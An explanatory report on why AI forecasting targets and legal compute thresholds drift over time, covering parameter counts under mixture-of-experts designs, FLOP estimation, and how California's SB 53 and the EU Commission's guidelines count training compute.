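# How AI forecasting targets and compute thresholds lose their meaning, and how to write ones that last

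## What a forecast target or legal trigger is meant to track

In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some at the frontier of capability, were each trained with no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this count includes the later stages of training. Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

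Forecasters and lawmakers both use such numbers to keep track of AI. Forecasters predict a number so that everyone can later agree on who was right, and lawmakers set one to decide which models carry legal duties. In both cases the number stands in for something else they care about, and problems start when it no longer tracks that thing.

### Targets and proxies

The target is what a forecaster or lawmaker cares about, such as dangerous capability or the automation of research. The proxy is a measurable number that stands in for it.

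Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will do the work of a software engineer. Nothing measures that directly, so the forecaster asks whether any model will score above 90 percent on a named coding test before 1 January 2028. The test score is a proxy for the target, which is engineering ability. The question also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide its answer. These specify which version of the test to use, how many attempts to allow, and whose report of the score counts.

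A legal threshold has the same parts. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, gives the text of the Californian statute. The legislators' target was "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" without burdening smaller companies behind it. The proxy is the number of operations used in training. The trigger, the condition that brings a model or developer under the law's duties, is more than 10^26 operations. A counting rule serves the same purpose as resolution criteria in a forecast. The legislators evidently expected the number to go out of date, because they ordered a state department to review the definition every year.

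A legal trigger has more time than a forecast question to become a bad proxy, because a statute stays in force until somebody amends it, while a question closes on its date. A bad proxy in a statute puts duties on the wrong companies, whereas a forecaster who uses one gets a correct answer but learns little from it.

Some bodies write the target itself into the rule instead of a proxy. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, contrasts definitions based on training compute with definitions based on relative capability, such as that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. This is close to what people mean by "frontier", but nobody can apply it until the model has been built and tested. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*,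 call training compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and grant that capability tests and risk estimates track risk better. They still prefer compute as a first filter because regulators can measure it cheaply and early, and they would have regulators examine the models it flags more closely before choosing safety measures.

Forecasters often use one proxy to predict another. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes the simplest method as predicting a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. It also describes a two-step method, which involves predicting a general capability rating and then using that rating to predict the score. Both methods forecast a test score, so the reader still has to infer the model's ability from it.

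### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts at the end of this stage, so lower is better. Researchers often express it as "perplexity", the same quantity on a different scale.

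Reinforcement learning comes next, and it does not affect pretraining loss. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and training makes such attempts more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

Researchers test what the finished model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One widely used benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

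A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most non-whole numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, under a stated rule for what is included. It is like the distance a car has travelled, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP when it runs for a week at 312 trillion operations per second.

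For pretraining there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations training performs on each parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses 2 operations to multiply the parameter by an incoming value and add the product to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the error, calculates how the error depends on the parameter and how it depends on the incoming value. The second calculation is needed to correct earlier layers. Each takes 2 operations, which adds 4 more.

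GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens in training:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

A thousand A100 chips running at their full rated speed would need about twelve days for this. In practice it would take longer, because chips in real training runs operate well below that speed. The 10^26 threshold is a little over 300 times higher.

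The formula is approximate. It leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, covers only pretraining, and assumes that the model uses every parameter to process every token, which is untrue of the mixture-of-experts designs many developers now use. But it requires only two numbers, and a developer knows both before training starts. For example, a team planning a model with one trillion parameters can calculate that training will cross 10^26 FLOP at roughly 17 trillion tokens.

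### Why these numbers were reasonable choices

The case for using size and compute as proxies rests on scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes and plotting the results. Loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow together. The curve is close to a power law, so over a wide range each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about the same factor. With an exponent of 0.05, close to early published fits, that factor is 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11 percent.

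The eleven percent matters because models with lower loss also did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, shows that MMLU scores rose with training compute and data. Developers were increasing model size, data and compute together. The article cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Under those conditions, someone who knew a model's parameter count could make a fair guess at its compute, and from that its test scores.

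Compute also had practical advantages as a measure. It is expensive, so a high threshold exempted universities and small firms without naming them. An outsider, such as a cloud provider, could check how much a developer used. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold would be hard to evade, because using less compute with the same design and training method would generally produce a weaker model.

From the beginning, compute was a looser guide to ability than to loss. Models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement until the model starts getting whole answers right. That may well explain the shape of the curve, but it is less reassuring to a regulator,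 because many outcomes that matter in use are also all-or-nothing, such as whether a sum is right or a car crashes. Even when compute was at its best as a proxy, it gave a reasonable estimate of a model's general level but a poor one of any particular skill.

### Four routes to drift

Drift is a change in what a fixed value of a proxy, such as 10^26 operations of training compute or a 90 percent benchmark score, implies about its target. It can happen in four ways.

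What a measure includes sometimes changes while its name stays the same. In published estimates, "training compute" has usually meant the final pretraining run alone, while the Californian statute adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A figure of 10^26 therefore describes a different amount of work under each convention.

The number can also stay the same while the capability it indicates changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. Anyone who used the relationship between loss and capability in earlier models to predict o3's capability would have badly underestimated it.

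Near the top of a benchmark's scale, large and trivial gains in capability produce similar scores. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent, so a plot of score against underlying capability forms an S-curve, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains. On the simplest such curve, the logistic, a one-unit gain in capability raises a middling model's score from 50 to 73 percent but a strong model's only from 95 to 98.

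The last way a proxy stops tracking its target is that people try to change the number once something depends on it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In this wording, "target" means the figure people aim for, which is the proxy in this report's terms.

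This could happen with pretraining loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one measure among several but call perplexity "gameable". Their example is a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, and so look weaker than it is.

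Companies wouldn't need to do anything so contrived. In its response to Pachocki, as Lorica reports it, Anthropic points out that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. They could report every loss honestly, and capability would still rise. This seems the likelier of the two dangers, because developers would only have to shift their effort to work the rule doesn't restrict.

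### Drift depends on the target

Whether a target or threshold has drifted can depend on what it was meant to do. The 10^26 compute threshold first appeared in a 2023 US executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The Center cites projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and objects that lawmakers meant to capture only a handful.

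That objection holds if the target is relative, meaning the few most advanced models of the day. A fixed compute threshold will eventually stop singling out those models as developers use more compute. If leading developers quadruple their compute every year, a threshold set at their current level will be a tenth of what they use in about 20 months, even if their methods don't change. If the target is an absolute level of danger, such as real help with building a weapon, then 200 models above the threshold may all deserve attention. California's legislators leaned towards the relative reading, but conceded in the statute's findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks.

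A compute threshold can err in both directions at once. As spending grows, unremarkable models exceed the threshold, while better methods let some remarkable ones stay below it, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, so Heim and Koessler find it unclear whether it should rise or fall over time.

### Ambiguity and plain error

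Ambiguity is one of two other faults that produce similar complaints, and it is present from the day a question or law is written. Suppose a model used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. If a rule mentions only "training compute", one careful reader might count only the pretraining and put the model below 10^26, while another might count both and put it above, and neither would be mistaken. Better drafting would have prevented the ambiguity, but drift can affect even a rule that every reader understands in the same way.

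A forecast can also just be wrong. Research from 2018, cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimated that training compute could keep growing at its pace for at most 3.5 to 10 years, so the trend would end between 2022 and 2028. The early end of that range was too early, since compute was still growing four- to fivefold a year in 2024. A FLOP still meant the same thing, so the miss showed that growth had lasted longer than the more cautious estimate allowed. When a target's meaning drifts, however, a forecaster can be right about the number and still have a false picture of the world.

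Ambiguity and drift can be hard to distinguish in practice, because technical change can make a previously harmless ambiguity matter. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. A compute threshold that didn't say whether to include fine-tuning would then have given the same result for nearly every model under either reading. The wording was ambiguous from the start, but this began to matter only as developers used more compute in the later stages of training.

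## Parameter counts after mixture-of-experts

The phrase "number of parameters" became ambiguous in the same way. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters to process each token, so it has only one parameter count. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a few percent of the parameters for each token. These models have two parameter counts, the total and the number used per token, and the first can be 30 times the second.

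Forecasters once had good reason to track a single parameter count for each model. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues analysed 237 milestone systems in *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* and found that model size had grown ten times faster since 2018 than before. They thought this trend would help to forecast capabilities, because scaling laws linked size to performance.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

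A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates the list of numbers that represents each token. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A dense model has one feed-forward network in each layer, and every token goes through it. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

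The Chinese company DeepSeek sets out its version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts for the router to choose from, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The layer works in four steps:

1. The router compares the token's list of numbers with a learned list for each expert, and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. It keeps the eight experts with the highest scores.
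3. It divides each of those eight scores by their sum, which produces weights that add up to 1.
4. The eight experts process the token. The layer multiplies each output by its weight and adds up the results, together with the shared expert's output and the original input.

Written as a formula, with x for the input, S for the shared expert, E for the chosen experts and g for their weights:

output = x + S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

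If the router picked only two experts, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.

Training has to keep the router from sending nearly all tokens to a few experts, which would leave the other experts untrained and the chips that hold them idle. DeepSeek adds a small number to each expert's score. After each training step, the software lowers this number for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The added number affects which experts the router picks, but not the weights on their outputs.

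### Total and active parameters

The model doesn't use the other 248 experts for that token. They still have to stay in memory, because the router selects experts again in every layer and the next token may use any of them. Total parameters therefore determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine its computation per token.

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3's parameters part by part, which makes it possible to derive both numbers. One expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, or about 44 million. A layer has 257 experts, including the shared one, and 58 of the model's 61 layers use this design:

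- all experts: 257 × 44 million × 58 ≈ 656 billion
- experts that one token uses: 9 × 44 million × 58 ≈ 23 billion
- everything else, mostly attention: about 15 billion

The model has 671 billion parameters in total. The active count comes to about 38 billion, but DeepSeek reports 37 billion. The difference disappears if the count excludes the table that converts incoming tokens into numbers, since each token uses only one row of it.

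A developer can increase a model's total parameters without changing the number of active parameters. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean model A.X K2 has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, and both models have 33 billion active parameters. Its experts have the same dimensions as DeepSeek's, so the 64 extra experts per layer added roughly 160 billion parameters, but the computation per token stayed about the same.

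### More parameters, less compute

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta avoided mixture-of-experts to keep training stable. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, followed five months later. Both are now mainly of historical interest, but their developers published enough to compare them directly.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
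| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0 | 61.6 |

Meta published its own compute figure. DeepSeek's follows from the shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens, with active parameters as the first number, which is the convention that *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses for mixture-of-experts models:

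6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 has two-thirds more parameters than Llama but was trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Anyone who put its total parameter count into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high, and would conclude that DeepSeek had used more compute than Meta.

The scores come from DeepSeek's own tests of both models before post-training. They don't show that the design alone made up for a tenfold difference in compute. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training data, and its lead was largest on those subjects. Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text. (The efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts also depends on scale, which a later section covers.)

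DeepSeek tested two other models in the same way. Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model, scored 85.0 on MMLU, just above a Llama model more than five times its size. DeepSeek-V2, with 236 billion total and 21 billion active parameters, scored 78.4. Ranking all four models by total parameters puts DeepSeek-V2 above Qwen, and ranking them by active parameters puts Llama first, so neither count matches the order of their MMLU scores.

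Comparing models from the same team removes some of the other differences between them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion total and 4 billion active parameters, which scored within a few points of the team's dense 32-billion-parameter model on every benchmark. In that comparison, the total count predicted the scores better than the active count. But on two tests of practical tool use, the mixture-of-experts model also beat Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has about 15 times as many total parameters and 14 times as many active ones.

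The gap between total and active parameter counts remains wide in 2026. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has one trillion total and 49 billion active parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Hugging Face's model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters for the flagship model of the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token.

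### The headline number

Parameter counts made headlines because they grew so fast. They rose from 117 million in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later (Erdil, 2024, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*). In 2021 Google's Switch Transformer set a new record of 1.6 trillion, about nine times GPT-3's count. But each of its mixture-of-experts layers sent a token to only one expert, so the model didn't use nine times as much computation per token.

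OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's parameter count in March 2023, citing competition and safety, and the other leading American labs also stopped disclosing sizes for their best models. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* repeats a rumoured figure of 1.8 trillion as fact, and adds that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months later.

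Outsiders now estimate model sizes from prices and speeds. Erdil noted that OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil used a model of serving costs to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, an eighth as many as GPT-4, and warned that this could be off by a factor of two. If the estimate is roughly right, the best models shrank by nearly a factor of ten as they improved.

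A single disclosure can change these estimates substantially. After Anthropic revealed how little compute most of its 2026 models had used, Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, lowered a guess for the active parameters of the Claude Opus 4 models from 650 billion to about 450 billion. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, price follows size only loosely. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, and Kimi (2026) lists a price of $15 for K3. K3 costs about seven times as much but has only about twice the active parameters and nearly three times the total.

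Even open developers tend to lead with the total parameter count rather than the smaller active count. Moonshot's launch post for K3 on 16 July 2026 gave a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the active count as undisclosed. Moonshot released the weights and configuration ten days later, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Until then, anyone estimating K3's training compute from the published total would have overestimated it by a factor of 27.

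### Forecasts about parameter counts

The question *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020), on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved Yes in March 2022, nearly four years early. Forecasters had given it a 90 percent chance. Yet the largest dense language model in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Google's PaLM, had 540 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the question's threshold.

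A different kind of model, a recommender system, may have settled the question. *Persia* (2021) presents software for training these systems, which suggest videos or products, and reports scaling a model to 100 trillion parameters. Nearly all the parameters in such a system are in lookup tables with an entry for each user or item, and each prediction uses only a few entries. This is a deep learning model with 100 trillion parameters by total count, but it provides almost no evidence about progress towards general AI.

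Adding the word "dense" changed the forecast. Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) kept the earlier question's parameter count and deadline. Forecasters gave it 28 percent at one point and 15 percent by late 2025.

A model can have a very high parameter count without being capable. In the comments on a similar market on the prediction site Manifold, *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*, one trader objected that "You never said it had to be any good", and another argued that a model exists as soon as its parameters have starting values, before any training. Somebody could also put 250 copies of Llama 3.1 405B behind a router and count 101 trillion parameters. Each token would go through only one copy, so the system would be no more capable than a single copy.

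Questions about closed models may also be impossible to resolve because nobody ever publishes the answer. On Metaculus' *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, the middle half of the forecast ran from 1.68 to 1.85 trillion, very close to the rumour. The question resolved as ambiguous, presumably because OpenAI never confirmed a figure, so the forecasters got no credit even if they were right.

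Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* has both faults. Traders put the chance that OpenAI trained the model "with over 1 trillion parameters" at 93 percent. A trillion total parameters is unremarkable, since *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an open model of that size. If the trillion refers to active parameters, GPT-5 would be a huge model, with nearly ten times as many active parameters as Kimi K3. OpenAI has published neither count for GPT-5.

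### Small models trained for longer

Parameter counts would be a poor guide to compute even if every model were dense, because developers also choose how much text to train on. For a fixed compute budget, doubling the parameters halves the number of training tokens. The compute-optimal size is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget. A larger model is trained on too little text, and a smaller one has too few parameters to make good use of its training text.

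Meta looked for this point by training models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at a range of small compute budgets. At each budget, plotting loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve, and Meta extended the trend in the lowest points to its full budget. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, which is why Llama's largest model has 405 billion parameters.

Earlier developers had built models that were too large for their data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 325 billion tokens, using 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind's Chinchilla used almost the same compute, 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. Chinchilla performed better across a wide range of tests with a quarter of the parameters.

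Compute-optimal training minimises the cost of training alone. A popular model also has to answer its users, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token:

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

Serving a model takes more compute than training it once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens for users as it did in training. A developer who expects heavy use will therefore choose a smaller model and train it well past the compute-optimal point, which researchers call overtraining. Training then takes more compute than that level of ability requires, but every later answer takes less. Meta did this with its smaller Llama 3 models. Llama 3 70B has as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 1.8 trillion, which took about eight times as much compute.

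Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter, compared with 19 for Chinchilla. *ÜberWeb* puts its training compute at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than was used for GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used more compute than Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion total parameters.

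### Fewer bits per parameter

Each parameter also takes up less space now. Developers used to store each one in 16 bits, or two bytes, and at that precision DeepSeek-V3 would fill about 1,340 gigabytes. Many now round them to 8 or 4 bits. *HyPAIC* (2026), a proposal for a personal AI computer, lists the size of Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, as 562.5 gigabytes in a 4-bit format. That is 4.5 bits per parameter rather than 4, because each small group of parameters is stored with a shared scaling factor.

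Rounding discards information, so a 4-bit parameter can hold less than a 16-bit one, though each counts as one parameter. Moonshot limits the effect on Kimi K3 by simulating the rounding during the later stages of training, so that the model adapts to it. At slightly more than 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need roughly 1,500 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3, which has less than a quarter as many parameters, would need close to the same amount at 16 bits.

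### What the counts still predict

With the precision stated, total parameters give a good estimate of memory:

memory for weights in bytes ≈ total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

For an open-weight model, this largely determines who can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for K3, which rules out nearly all individuals and many companies. The 36-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model would need about 20 gigabytes of memory at 4.5 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single high-end graphics card.

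The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 billion FLOP per token and DeepSeek-V3 about 74 billion. The active count also affects speed, because a chip has to read the active parameters from memory before producing the next token. When a provider serves many users at once, their tokens go to different experts, so the chips read most of the model, but that reading is shared across users. The cost of serving a model therefore depends on both the total and active parameter counts and on how busy the service is.

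## What counts as training compute

Multiplying a model's active parameters by its training tokens, and then by six, gives a good estimate of pretraining compute. But developers also use compute to write training data, grade the model's attempts, train helper models and test ideas that fail. There is no agreed rule for which of these to include in the total, so "used 8 × 10^25 FLOP" is ambiguous unless the rule is specified.

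The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, define training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, the Commission counts the computation that contributes directly to parameter updates. It uses a broader, cumulative total to decide whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds safety duties.

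### Why the counting rule began to matter

According to a 2025 article that Epoch AI wrote with policy writers at Google DeepMind, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the Act, so the disputed items hardly mattered.

The effect on a threshold is easy to calculate. If the disputed items make up a share s of the broad total, the choice of rule changes the result for any model whose broad total lies between

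threshold and threshold ÷ (1 − s)

With a threshold of 10^26, that range ends at 1.05 × 10^26 if the share is 5 percent, and few models will fall inside it. If the share is 60 percent, the range extends to 2.5 × 10^26.

Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training, which consists largely of reinforcement learning, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a reasoning stage that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up in roughly four to seven months. Its growth would then have to slow because the developer's supply of chips limits it. Generating synthetic data can also use a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

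### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses computation both to generate attempts and to learn from them. Each generated token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If the model learns once from every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the total.

Developers often discard some of the attempts a model generates during training. *MENTOR* (2025), which trains small models to use tools, has the model make ten attempts at each question. Methods of this kind usually compare each attempt with the group's average, so the model learns little from a question if all ten attempts earn the same score. Once a developer generates more than three tokens for every token the model learns from, generation takes more computation than learning. If the developer generates five tokens for every one the model learns from, a rule that counts only parameter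 updates leaves out 10 of every 16 FLOP.

Chip time can mislead in the other direction. While a model generates text, its chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. The Commission's formula for estimating compute from hardware allows for this:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. A developer who assumes the same utilisation for generating attempts as for pretraining will probably overestimate the compute used.

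### Synthetic data, teachers and reward models

Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. Suppose a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The Commission counts the computation for all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. It doesn't count the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. As worded, this exception lets a developer reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data.

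Distillation, which means training a student model on a stronger teacher model's outputs, uses compute to train the teacher, generate its outputs, and train the student. Leaving out the teacher can make a method seem to need little compute. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports 16.4 GPU-hours for the Prep-OPD method and 36.9 for an alternative, FastOPD. These figures exclude the teacher's preparation and reinforcement learning, so they show which student took less compute to train but not which method took less overall.

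Counting the teacher's full training also has a problem, because one teacher can have several students, and adding its compute to each student's total counts the same work several times.

Reward models score attempts that a simple program can't mark, such as essays. A developer has to train the reward model and then run it on every attempt. The Commission exempts the training but has no exemption for running the model, so running it seems to fall under the Commission's general rule of counting whatever compute contributes to capabilities.

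### Failed runs and older models

Research papers seldom state how much computation went into runs they don't report. One exception is *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), which gives about 6,500 GPU-hours for its published experiments and roughly 10,000 for the whole project, including pilots, infrastructure work and unused runs. Counting only the published experiments would miss about a third of the total. This was a small academic project, and the share at a large company could be quite different.

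Developers also continue training older models instead of starting again. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model built from an open-weight one. Its developers expect to build later generations from their own earlier versions, and argue that after a few rounds the original dependence will be "of little relevance". It still matters for counting compute, because the new model benefits from the earlier training. If the count restarts with every release, a model can accumulate any amount of training without crossing a threshold, but if the count never restarts, every minor update to a model already above the threshold will also exceed it.

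### Numerical precision

Chips perform arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations at 16 bits and 15 days at 8 bits. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the arithmetic in training DeepSeek-V3.

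The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. A rule could reasonably count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, because it is less precise. A run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits would then count as 8 × 10^25. California's SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations", which prevents a developer from avoiding the count by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

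Mixing up numerical precisions can also cause errors. If someone puts a chip's 16-bit speed into the hardware formula for an 8-bit run, but uses the correct utilisation for 8 bits, they will get half the true training compute.

### One model, three totals

The figures in this ledger are invented. A developer continues training its own older model, which has 200 billion active parameters. The developer also uses a teacher model with 300 billion active parameters and a reward model with 100 billion, both of which it trained itself. The last three columns are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

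| Item | Calculation | Narrow rule | Commission's rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the older model | 6 × 200 billion × 25 trillion tokens | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Continued pretraining | 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Learning from attempts | 6 × 200 billion × 5 trillion | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Generating attempts, including discarded ones | 2 × 200 billion × 25 trillion | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
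| Scoring attempts with the reward model | 2 × 100 billion × 25 trillion | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generating private synthetic data with the teacher | 2 × 300 billion × 15 trillion | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Training the reward model | 6 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | – | – | 0.3 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 300 billion × 20 trillion | – | – | 3.6 |
| Failed and exploratory runs | assumed | – | – | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | **6.0** | **8.4** | **13.8** |

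The narrow rule counts only updates to the model's own parameters and gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The broad rule gives 1.38 × 10^26, so the model is below a threshold of 10^26 under the narrow rule and above it under the broad one. Counting only the latest pretraining run would give 2.4 × 10^25, less than a fifth of the broad total. All three totals exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

### California's wording

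Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the training compute count "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models, reward models or failed runs.

The three narrow items in the ledger clearly count. Generating attempts and scoring them are parts of reinforcement learning, so they very probably count too, which brings the total to 7.5 × 10^25. But a court could read "shall include" as introducing a minimum list rather than a complete one, add the remaining items, and put the model above 10^26.

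California's Department of Technology has to review the definition every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three criteria favour a narrower count, since a developer can't know in advance how many runs will fail, and outsiders may never learn about the failed ones.

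### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) had recommended a similar structure in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, with computation included by default. They wrote that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, because training methods were changing so quickly.

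Besides the training of teacher and reward models, the exceptions cover evaluations, safety testing and experiments that help only through what people learn from them. They also cover recomputation, in which training software discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them during the backward pass. Recomputation can add as much as 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, so a developer that estimates compute from chip use could overstate it by as much as a third unless it subtracts this work.

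Providers have to estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, so a company could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that later used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

When a company continues training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. When another company modifies the model, that company normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, the threshold would be roughly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the second company can't determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and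 a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The rule is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the rule in 2025 and presented it as a rule for the future.

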